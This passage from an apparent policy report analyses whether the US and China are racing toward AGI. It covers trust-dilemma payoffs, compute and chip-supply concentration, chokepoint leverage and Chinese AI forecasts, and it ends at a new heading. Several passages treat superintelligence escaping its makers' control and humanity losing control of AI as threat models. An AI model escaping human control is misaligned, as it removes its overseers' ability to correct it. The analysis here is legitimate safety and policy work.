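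### The best case that China is racing

A published plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want. As Abiri notes, outsiders can't follow policy debates in Beijing, so scholars must infer intentions from speeches and changes in the rules. Both offer some evidence of a race.

Xi Jinping has talked about AI in competitive terms for years. In 2018 he ordered China to take the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he told a Politburo study session that AI was a strategic technology and that China had to master advanced chips and basic software. Earlier that year the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the Communist Party newspaper, People's Daily, that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers.

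Chinese regulators have also softened their proposed rules for AI companies. The draft rules for generative AI would have required providers to get a licence in advance, but the final version of July 2023 dropped this blanket requirement and a clause on truth and accuracy that companies could not realistically have met. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The final rules were still restrictive, requiring companies to file their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values".

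The chief executives of several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said that they are pursuing AGI. The government's newest national planning document, the 15th Five-Year Plan, also goes slightly further than AI Plus did. In the plan, released in March 2026, the government undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording too cautious to commit China to any particular approach, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and less dramatic than the English term. Still, the plan appeared only seven months after AI Plus, which did not mention AGI, and the new wording could be an early sign that the government is slowly changing its mind.

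Chip policy is harder to interpret. In a November 2026 interview, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build up its own chip industry. He added that China was probably many years behind (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The small orders fit a long rivalry better than a sprint towards AGI. A government that was sprinting and short of compute would presumably buy every good chip it could get, whereas one that expected a rivalry lasting decades, in which its opponent might cut off supplies at any time, would accept slower progress in return for independence.

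Beijing's heavy support for its chipmakers is also ambiguous evidence of a race to AGI, because a country needs chips both to build AGI and to put ordinary AI into its factories. Wang was a contractor who wanted the Pentagon to spend more when he claimed that China was outspending the United States three to one. His figure is also a poor guide to the present because of American companies' investments since then.

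This evidence shows that the Chinese government wants to be strong in AI and independent of American suppliers, and that Chinese companies would like to build AGI. It doesn't show that the government has made AGI its goal or expects the first country to build it to dominate the rest. The public record therefore doesn't show the shared finish line that the strong version requires. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened chip controls, and they see nothing yet like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

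The benefit of winning is also uncertain. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities jumped too fast for others to keep up and it could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Nobody can test either condition yet. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and other analysts expect spies to erode any lead quickly. However, two governments could still race if both believed that winning would bring a decisive advantage, even if they were wrong.

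### How belief in a race could start one

Critics worry that believing in a race could create one. Suppose officials in one country decide that a rival government is racing for a decisive advantage. They come to see safety rules as a handicap, so they repeal them or decline to pass new ones. They also try to cut off the rival's access to chips and publicly declare that they intend to dominate. Officials in the rival country conclude that caution would leave them exposed, and they speed up too. Neither government trusts an offer to slow down together, since it could be a trick to gain time. The officials who first feared a race can then cite the rival's behaviour as proof that they were right.

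American behaviour fits the early steps fairly well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the White House described the order's requirements as a threat to American technological leadership. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters called necessary to beat China. It did not become law. In California, opponents of a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". But companies dislike regulation anyway and would have used other arguments without China. Belief in the race probably made their case more persuasive, though it's hard to say by how much.

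China's part in the sequence is harder to document. Its regulators softened their rules on generative AI nine months after the American chip controls, but they may have just wanted economic growth. The most direct evidence is an anecdote from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is the mechanism the critics describe, but one remark isn't enough to establish how common it is.

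Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". In his view it makes sense only if a lead gained this way lasts, if regulation slows companies down, and if the gain in speed is worth more to national security than the protection given up. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The American lead looks larger in late 2026, but even a nine-month lead is short compared with the time a country would need to rebuild its safety rules and the agencies that enforce them.

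Katzke and Futerman grant what advocates of racing believe, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, and argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous. A rival that saw defeat coming might attack the leading country's data centres. A system that could overpower a superpower's army could also escape its makers' control, and if they did keep control of it, a handful of people would have enough power to end democracy at home. They conclude that a well-informed government would prefer that nobody race.

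They model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Their illustrative scores, with higher numbers for better outcomes, are these:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to it on average. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these scores, even a little trust is enough to justify holding back, which is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

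The result depends heavily on the scores, though, and nobody knows what they should be. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome, yet their table scores it only slightly below a race that might kill everyone. If being at an adversary's mercy scored −50 instead of 0, the United States would have to be about 86 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. And if winning against a rival that held back were worth more than 10, each side would race whatever it expected the other to do. The trust dilemma would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many advocates of racing already see the situation.

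In one of the paper's examples, the United States decides to race China to build a superintelligence, although everyone might die. It thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it chooses the less likely one. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

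Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be good enough, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that are easy to see from outside and separate from civilian AI. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder. The separation from civilian AI is already doubtful. The companies that hope to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and an inspector who counted the chips in a data centre would not know whether they were used for superintelligence or for those products.

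Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give three reasons for the United States not to provoke a race: it might lose, the race might lead to a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. They consider Leopold Aschenbrenner's reply that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it for safety. They doubt that China would let the lead grow without responding, or that the Trump administration would give up any of it for safety.

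The harder objection is that China might race whatever Americans say. Its companies already want AGI, and a clear demonstration of what such systems can do might do more than any slogan to persuade its government to race. Rendall and colleagues don't claim to know otherwise, but some of what they recommend would help whether or not China races. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want its enemy to lose control of its weapons. For the same reason, a government could share a method for keeping AI under control even with a country it was racing.

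### The dialogue that began in September 2026

Belief in a race does not seem to rule out agreement. In 2026, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, and Trump later declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet after Xi's visit to Washington that September, the two governments announced regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

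*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had proposed the term as a new name for AI in general because he disliked the old one. The two titles therefore probably don't reflect different goals, and the American one is no evidence that either government had set out to build machines that outperform people at everything.

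Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that each side would use the talks to share its methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The talks would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the two countries would keep competing. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips again, this time including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

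Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on one specific point, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The published Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention the military.

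These events count against the simplest form of the self-fulfilling argument, since two governments that talk about AI as a contest managed to agree on something. But they agreed only on matters that slow neither of them down. Nothing they announced limits how capable a model may be or how much compute a company may use, and Bessent continued to describe an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The alert channel could still be valuable, because a government that can ask about a strange incident is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

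The two governments constantly adjust to each other on chips and safety, and this affects other countries. The new chip rule applies to data centres in those countries, but they are not part of the dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit of Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI.

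## The argument that only two powers matter

A scenario writer can have good reasons to leave other countries out even if the United States and China are not racing. Kokotajlo's remark that AI will steamroll everything else is a short version of them, and a similar shorthand has reached business readers, as when JPMorganChase calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

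1. AI capability will decide geopolitical outcomes.
2. Once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage compounds.
3. Only the United States and China have the compute, talent and money to build frontier AI.
4. No other country can withhold something the two need, copy what they build, or buy access to it in time to matter.

If all four are true, other countries' choices would not change how a scenario ends, and a writer could reasonably leave those countries out.

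### The fullest statement of the argument

The December 2025 paper *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* works out what governments would do if no international agreement stopped them from developing dangerous AI. The modellers think the outcome of fast AI progress is easier to predict than most futures, because a single factor, access to AI capabilities, would overwhelmingly determine it. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. Eventually it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can overpower every other actor.

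Under these assumptions, superpowers are likely to race, with heavy state funding and state-level security. A superpower that falls behind can also attack. If progress is easy to predict, or the leader fails to hide how far it has come, the laggard will see that it is going to lose and has one last chance to prevent this. The modellers therefore expect one of three outcomes: one superpower dominates the world for good, the superpowers fight a highly destructive war, or humans lose control of the AI and either die out or never regain power.

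Middle powers, the states with economic or diplomatic weight that can't match the US or China at the frontier of AI, have few options in the paper. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by refusing to supply it, but the modellers expect superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers could threaten to use nuclear weapons, but such a threat works best against a clear act, such as an invasion, and AI research involves no equally clear act to forbid. A government also can't carry out a small part of a nuclear threat as a warning.

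That leaves what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. For this to work, the patron would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. The patron would then have to respect the sovereignty of an ally that could no longer resist it.

The modellers are less confident about what would happen if AI levels off before it can automate AI research, because no single factor would then determine the outcome. They still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automate large parts of their economies.

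The paper's assumptions that superpowers will race and that coordination will fail are both open to dispute. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Both objections concern what the superpowers would do, so someone could accept them and still think that only the superpowers matter.

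### Whether AI capability decides everything

The modellers' own account of war counts against the idea of a single deciding factor, because in it a superpower with worse AI can still wreck the leader's programme by force. Until somebody has a decisive advantage, older kinds of power matter a great deal, and several countries besides the United States and China have them. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to keep nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, since these would give them leverage. It also advises them to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, because powerful AI is worth much more to a country that can make things with it.

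Many governments are betting that AI will be valuable mainly in combination with other things. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. The Council is unsure whether their wish to control their own AI is realistic.

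The modellers also treat an AI's skill at AI research as the sole driver of all strategically relevant capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for the possibility that AI systems get much better at research benchmarks without improving as much at broader, economically valuable tasks. A country with such systems could have a huge lead on those benchmarks and find it hard to turn that lead into better submarines or a larger economy.

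The first premise is therefore plausible once superintelligence exists, but much weaker for the years before, which a scenario that starts in the present has to cover.

### How a lead can grow while the lag stays the same

A lag in months is how long a follower takes to reach the leader's present level. It doesn't measure the size of the gap between them, which also depends on how quickly the leader is improving.

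Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every four months and the follower is four months behind. The leader is then one doubling ahead, a factor of 2. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month and the follower still reaches each level four months late, the leader is four doublings ahead, a factor of 16. In general, the factor is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. The table also includes a lag of six and a half months, one of the current estimates for the best Chinese models.

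| Capability doubles every | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | about 3 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | about 90 times |

This is the mild case, because the follower speeds up as much as the leader. If only the leader automated its research and the follower kept doubling every four months, a leader that started one doubling ahead would be 16 times as capable as the follower after four months and 128 times as capable after eight. The follower would then need another 28 months to reach the level the leader had at eight months.

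By the same arithmetic, if progress stops, a follower with a four-month lag catches up four months later. The numbers also depend on how capability is measured, and it has no agreed unit. Nobody knows whether a factor of 16 would be enough to disarm a nuclear power.

Cunningham and colleagues use a series of economic models to try to determine whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself in this way. The models represent AI progress as a set of feedback loops between AI and AI research. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities.

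In an example with made-up numbers, a 1 percent gain in capability raises research output by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent of extra research output raises capability by 0.8 percent. Multiplying the two effects gives 0.4, so the original 1 percent gain brings a further 0.4 percent, then 0.16 percent, and so on, for a total of about 1.7 percent. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the one before and progress would keep accelerating by itself.

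By their rough calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough for that, though they appear to be getting stronger. In a July 2026 post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists complain that people define "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Most definitions involve AI speeding up AI research, which can happen without the process sustaining itself. The modellers' compounding lead requires a process that is close to self-sustaining.

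Outsiders may not notice when the loops pass that point. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In this model, a developer can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be very fast without crossing it. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore weak evidence of whether any developer has crossed it.

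Estimates of what happens next differ widely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to a straight line, because adding agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition and waste. On current evidence, the compounding lead is a forecast, though it may be a good one. Even so, six years would give other governments far more time than the single year in which most of *AI 2027* takes place.

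### Who has the compute, the money and the talent

There is better evidence for the claim that only two countries can build frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. An earlier Epoch AI dataset of large chip clusters put China's share somewhat higher in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise to around 15 percent by 2031, when Europe's will be around 5 percent.

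| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Large AI clusters by location, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Assumed ownership in 2031 (Europe 2031) | about 69% | about 15% | about 16% |

The figures for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total, which would put the total near 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*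 (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so China would have roughly 12 percent, which is close enough to the other estimates to suggest that none of them is far off.

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location suggests. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5 percent. All of Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

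Training is even more concentrated. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. The database includes only selected models, so it doesn't measure what every country is doing.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, around 2 percent of US economic output. No other country's companies, including China's, come near that. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Huawei, which makes China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, will probably produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest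 American one.

Talent is spread more widely. China produces more doctorates in science and engineering each year than the United States. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, a 2026 study of international research ties, finds the field splitting into an American and a Chinese sphere, but several European countries still work closely with both. Britain and Germany, both large producers of AI research, are integrated with the United States but not with China. Researchers in those countries add to what the two powers can do. This gives the argument some support, but it also means that the two powers depend on people they don't govern.

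By these measures the United States is far ahead of every other country, and China is more like the rest of the world than like the United States. China stands out from the rest because one government has authority over its tenth of the world's compute, and because its companies have stayed within about half a year of the American frontier despite limited compute.

Epoch AI notes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, so that record also suggests a third country could in principle follow closely with less compute than its rivals' national totals imply. But it would have to gather that compute in one place, and Chinese developers have had advantages that are hard to repeat, including a large home market and access to chips abroad.

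A newcomer would also be late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre typically takes 22 months to go from approval to running its first chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A typical German project approved at the end of 2026 would therefore start up in the middle of 2030. Speed depends partly on policy, however. In their financial model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth place among ten countries as a site for AI data centres, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

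### Copying the result or buying it

A country that can't build frontier AI may be able to use someone else's. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so their estimated lag of six and a half to nine months is a fair guide to how far open models trail the frontier. Some open models also need surprisingly little hardware. Stanford HAI reports that one of them, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, does about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

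A six-month-old model is probably good enough for a tax office or a hospital. A government defending its power grid against an attacker with the newest model has more reason to worry, especially if capability starts doubling every month and the gap between the two models grows from 3 times to 90 times. Copying also depends on someone continuing to publish models. If the Chinese government decided that its best models were too valuable or too dangerous to give away, most of the world would lose its nearest substitute for American AI.

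Buying access avoids the lag as long as the seller offers its newest model to everyone, but a company that has automated its research may prefer to keep its best system for itself. A foreign provider could also raise its prices, ration its capacity or obey an order from its government to stop. AI is a service that needs constant updating, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that no country can stockpile it. Even a copy running in a local data centre would soon fall behind without the provider's help.

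Countries buying access can get better terms if they have something to offer. The United Arab Emirates traded capital and energy for privileged access to American models, and Chatham House describes it as dependent on US technology but "not a vassal state". So whether a country can buy access in time depends largely on what it could withhold.

### When a chokepoint gives real leverage

A chokepoint is a supply that AI needs and that very few firms or states can provide. Advanced chipmaking has several, most of them outside the United States and China. It starts with extremely pure silicon, which comes from a few producers in the United States, Germany and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on that silicon, and its most advanced machines cost roughly $380 million each. The World Economic Forum's *The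 myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) explains that ASML in turn relies on two German companies, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. TSMC in Taiwan uses ASML's machines to make almost every leading AI chip. South Korea is a major source of the memory that these chips need.

The think tank CSIS, in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, counts the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among the countries that control key chokepoints. Asia Times considers Taiwan's position the strongest of the Asian economies it compares, because Taiwan's part of the supply chain is among the hardest to replace.

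Being hard to replace helps a supplier, but an embargo gives it leverage only if the buyer is hurt soon enough and the supplier can withstand retaliation. That depends on how long the buyer's stocks last, how quickly the buyer can build a substitute, and how it can retaliate.

Stocks of machines and chips differ a lot along the supply chain, so an embargo by TSMC would be felt sooner than one by ASML. If ASML stopped shipping machines tomorrow, TSMC would go on making chips with the ones it has, and the loss would appear later, as factories that couldn't open or expand. An embargo by TSMC would stop most of the expected growth in AI compute, though existing data centres would keep running for some time because companies replace AI chips and servers every three to six years. The world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, about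 70 percent of the compute in use a year from now would come from chips not yet delivered. At the slower rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, where the computing power of new chips sold grows about 2.5 times a year, the share would still be around 60 percent.

Timing is therefore very important. If AI research starts to compound mainly through better algorithms, the leader might reach superintelligence on chips it already owns, and a government that only then stopped deliveries would be too late. The same embargo two or three years earlier could have kept the leader from getting there.

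The best evidence on substitutes comes from China, which American and allied export controls have cut off from some of the most advanced equipment. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014 but still depends on foreign suppliers. Janet Egan of the think tank CNAS told TIME that limited access to advanced chips has been the main constraint on the country's AI progress.

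Memory is a good example. Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's usable supplies of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips require, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period, which would offset part of that gain. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap of about 100-fold in total computing power, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei could be producing around 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia by 2028 if it has no foreign memory.

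So the modellers' "handful of years" may be optimistic for a superpower on its own. The United States would start from a much better position than China did, since it is already home to Nvidia and other leading chip designers. But a handful of years is a long time in a contest that the modellers expect one side to win for good. If suppliers delayed the United States but not China by three years, the delay would be at least four times the present US lead. On the paper's own assumptions about how much a lead matters, the power to delay could decide who wins, though the paper mentions it as a minor exception.

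Retaliation is the larger difficulty for a government that wants to use a chokepoint. A Dutch ban on lithography exports might take a year or more to hurt American AI companies, whereas Washington could cut off Dutch access to American AI services in a day. Taiwan depends on American support against China, so it would be very reluctant to stop supplying American companies. China can retaliate too. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes China's hold on the critical raw materials, magnets and batteries that makers of robots and other smart devices around the world need.

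Force is another possible response, although it could easily destroy the chip production both sides want. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, predicts that a war would cut off everyone's access to Taiwanese chips but disrupt China's own chip production much less. Epoch AI's study of whole economies, however, finds China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. Both can be right, because cars and appliances also need chips. China might lose less AI compute than the United States in such a war and still suffer more economic damage.

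Acting together would help the suppliers, because a superpower would lose more by punishing five countries than one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see similar possibilities for countries that host data centres, and compare a bloc of them to the oil exporters in OPEC. They think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an oil exporter can cut production and sell the oil later, while a government that shuts down a foreign company's data centre may never get another one.

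The leverage a supplier needs also depends on what it demands. Forcing a superpower to abandon superintelligence would take enormous leverage, which no single supplier seems to have. Getting guaranteed access to a model, a place for inspectors or a seat in negotiations would take much less. A chokepoint that lasts three years might be enough for that, provided that the supplier makes its demands before the superpower has large stocks and ready substitutes.

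### What remains if a premise fails

The claim about compute and money has the most evidence, but it does little to support the conclusion that only two powers matter, because a country can change how a scenario ends without building frontier AI. That conclusion rests mainly on the claim that nobody else can withhold supplies, or copy or buy what they need, in time. How much time they have depends on whether the leader's advantage compounds.

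If a lead in AI doesn't compound, the United States and China may remain the only countries at the frontier, but others can use nearly the same technology a few months later. What they do with it, and whose systems they buy, would then affect the outcome. If AI capability is only one source of power among several, armies, factories and raw materials still matter, and so do the countries that have them. If a third contender appears, a writer has to add one more main character but could still leave out most of the world. And if a chokepoint in chip production gives the countries that control it leverage, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea become actors even if the other three premises hold, at least until the superpowers have enough chips.

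Taken strictly, the argument that only two powers matter leaves room for only one. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and its best models are at least half a year behind. If a lead compounds once research is automated, China loses too. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* still gives lagging superpowers a role because they could attack the leader before it is too late. But Russia has more nuclear weapons than China and could make the same threat. The paper treats a middle power's nuclear threats as too vague to rely on, yet a Chinese threat to strike at an unspecified level of AI progress would be vague in the same way. China's larger economy and army would make its threat more credible, though that is a difference of degree.

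The argument is strongest for the last chapters of a scenario, after one country's AI has pulled far ahead. It is a much weaker reason to leave other countries out of the chapters set in the late 2020s, when the chips for that AI have not been made and some of the countries that produce such chips could still refuse to make them.

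## How AI futures are written in China

China has a major role in nearly every scenario discussed so far, but Americans and Europeans wrote most of them. Chinese institutions also publish a lot about the future of AI, but their writing reads very differently. A brief search in Chinese and English found no long Chinese scenario that, like *AI 2027*, gives dates for events and shows governments and companies responding to each other, though the search was too small to rule one out.

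Most Chinese writing about the future of advanced AI falls into five kinds: state plans, technology forecasts, scholars' essays, risk assessments, and fiction or satire. Each kind is meant for different readers, which makes it easy to misread from abroad. For example, a percentage in a state plan is a target for officials to meet, while a company may put the same percentage in a report to help sell equipment.

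### Plans and technology forecasts

The State Council wrote AI Plus, its 2025 AI adoption plan, for ministries and local governments. Under the plan, as Scott Singer describes it in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, China would be halfway to building AI into six priority areas within about a year. Within a decade, it would have completed an industrial revolution, faster than its rollout of the internet and with a larger economic effect.

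Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, then sketches two futures the planners don't want. In one, investment runs short, local governments waste money by competing with each other, or the technology hits unexpected limits. In the other, AI spreads so fast that new graduates can't find work and the state struggles to contain the unrest. Chinese investors, employers and local officials decide the outcome in both, and the United States is at most the rival that gains if China fails.

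One of the plan's six areas is global cooperation, which includes helping the Global South develop its own AI. Other countries therefore appear in the plan mainly as recipients of Chinese help.

Technology forecasts look further ahead, in one case to 2049, the People's Republic's hundredth anniversary. A scientific forum in Tengchong, in the south-western province of Yunnan, released *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049* in December 2025. Research arms of Huawei, Tencent and China Mobile contributed to the report, along with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state power company, according to CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel. Senior officials attended the forum, and CAST's *Tengchong Scientists Forum 2025 Opens in Yunnan* (2025) lists Yunnan's Party secretary among the speakers. But the report is not binding, and Ma warns against reading it as an official position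 in *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*.

The report's contributors expect early versions of AGI to be at work in core industries by 2030. They forecast that by 2035 AI will be able to partly improve itself and employment will be changing substantially. By 2049, they expect AI to be superintelligent and to make discoveries that would have taken people decades.

The fourteen years between partial self-improvement and superintelligence are a major difference from *AI 2027*, where a similar step takes months. Like Andrew Yao and Zhu Songchun, the contributors think that AGI needs a body, and they argue that AI can't learn to improve itself in a purely digital world. That would help explain the slow pace, because a robot handling real objects can't run its experiments thousands of times faster than a person. If they are right, a lead in AI would compound slowly,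 and governments outside the two leading countries would have more than a decade to respond. Their view is far from certain, because programming doesn't need a body and American companies already report that AI does much of theirs.

Ma was struck most by how little hesitation the report contains. It doesn't call for a pause or slowdown, and it treats risk as a matter of guiding technology so that it respects human dignity and doesn't widen social gaps. Her long summary rarely mentions countries. Several design fusion reactors and space transport becomes "multipolar", but no government gains or loses anything because of AI.

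Huawei published its own outlook three months earlier. Huawei (2025) presented it as a guide to the next ten years of digital change, and its researchers held more than 200 workshops to prepare it. The Chinese edition, Huawei's *智能世界 2035* ("Intelligent World 2035"), comes closer than the Tengchong report to considering several futures. It describes three possible paths for AGI:

- Bigger models trained with more computing power keep improving until they reach AGI.
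- That approach stops working, and a new kind of model replaces today's.
- Progress levels off for a long time, and companies concentrate on making better use of the models they have.

Huawei doesn't give any of these a probability, but it clearly leans towards the second. It points out that a new type of model started each earlier revolution in AI, and it expects another within the decade.

It also predicts that the world will have 100,000 times as much computing power in 2035 as in 2025, which means growth of about 3.2 times a year. The world's AI compute has grown at roughly that rate since 2022, so Huawei is in effect assuming that the trend will last another ten years. Huawei would also benefit if people believed this prediction, since it sells computing equipment.

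Huawei's forecast that more than 90 percent of Chinese households will have an intelligent robot by 2035 is harder to defend. The Tengchong report, to which Huawei's research institute contributed, predicts that about 30 percent of households will have begun considering a purchase by then. Huawei may be counting simpler machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, but the gap between the two figures shows why a single number in this kind of report deserves little weight. Some of Huawei's older predictions can already be checked. *智能世界，触手可及* (2019) ("The Intelligent World Is Within Reach") predicted that by 2025 about 97 percent of large companies would use AI and 14 percent of the world's households would have a domestic robot.

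Huawei warns that a few countries and companies could keep most of the gains from AI, which would split the world into "AI-strong" and "AI-weak" countries. It proposes cheap access, training and international cooperation as remedies. It presents the weak countries as needing help and doesn't discuss what they might do for themselves or demand in return. Its chapter on cities gives foreign places a more active role, citing Singapore, Seoul and Barcelona as examples of good practice.

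Chinese ministries also have institutes that study technology for them, such as the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), under the industry ministry. Some of CCID's work passes on Western foresight. It translated the World Economic Forum's list of ten emerging technologies, *2025年十大新兴技术* (2025), hoping Chinese government departments would find it useful. A few months later, CCID's *从麦肯锡《2025 年技术趋势展望》看我国未来产业前沿技术进展* (2025) reviewed a McKinsey report on 13 technologies and drew lessons for Chinese industry, including a need for more self-reliance. Officials who read these bulletins get a view of the future shaped partly by Western consultants and business groups, along with Chinese policy advice.

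### Essays on war and world order

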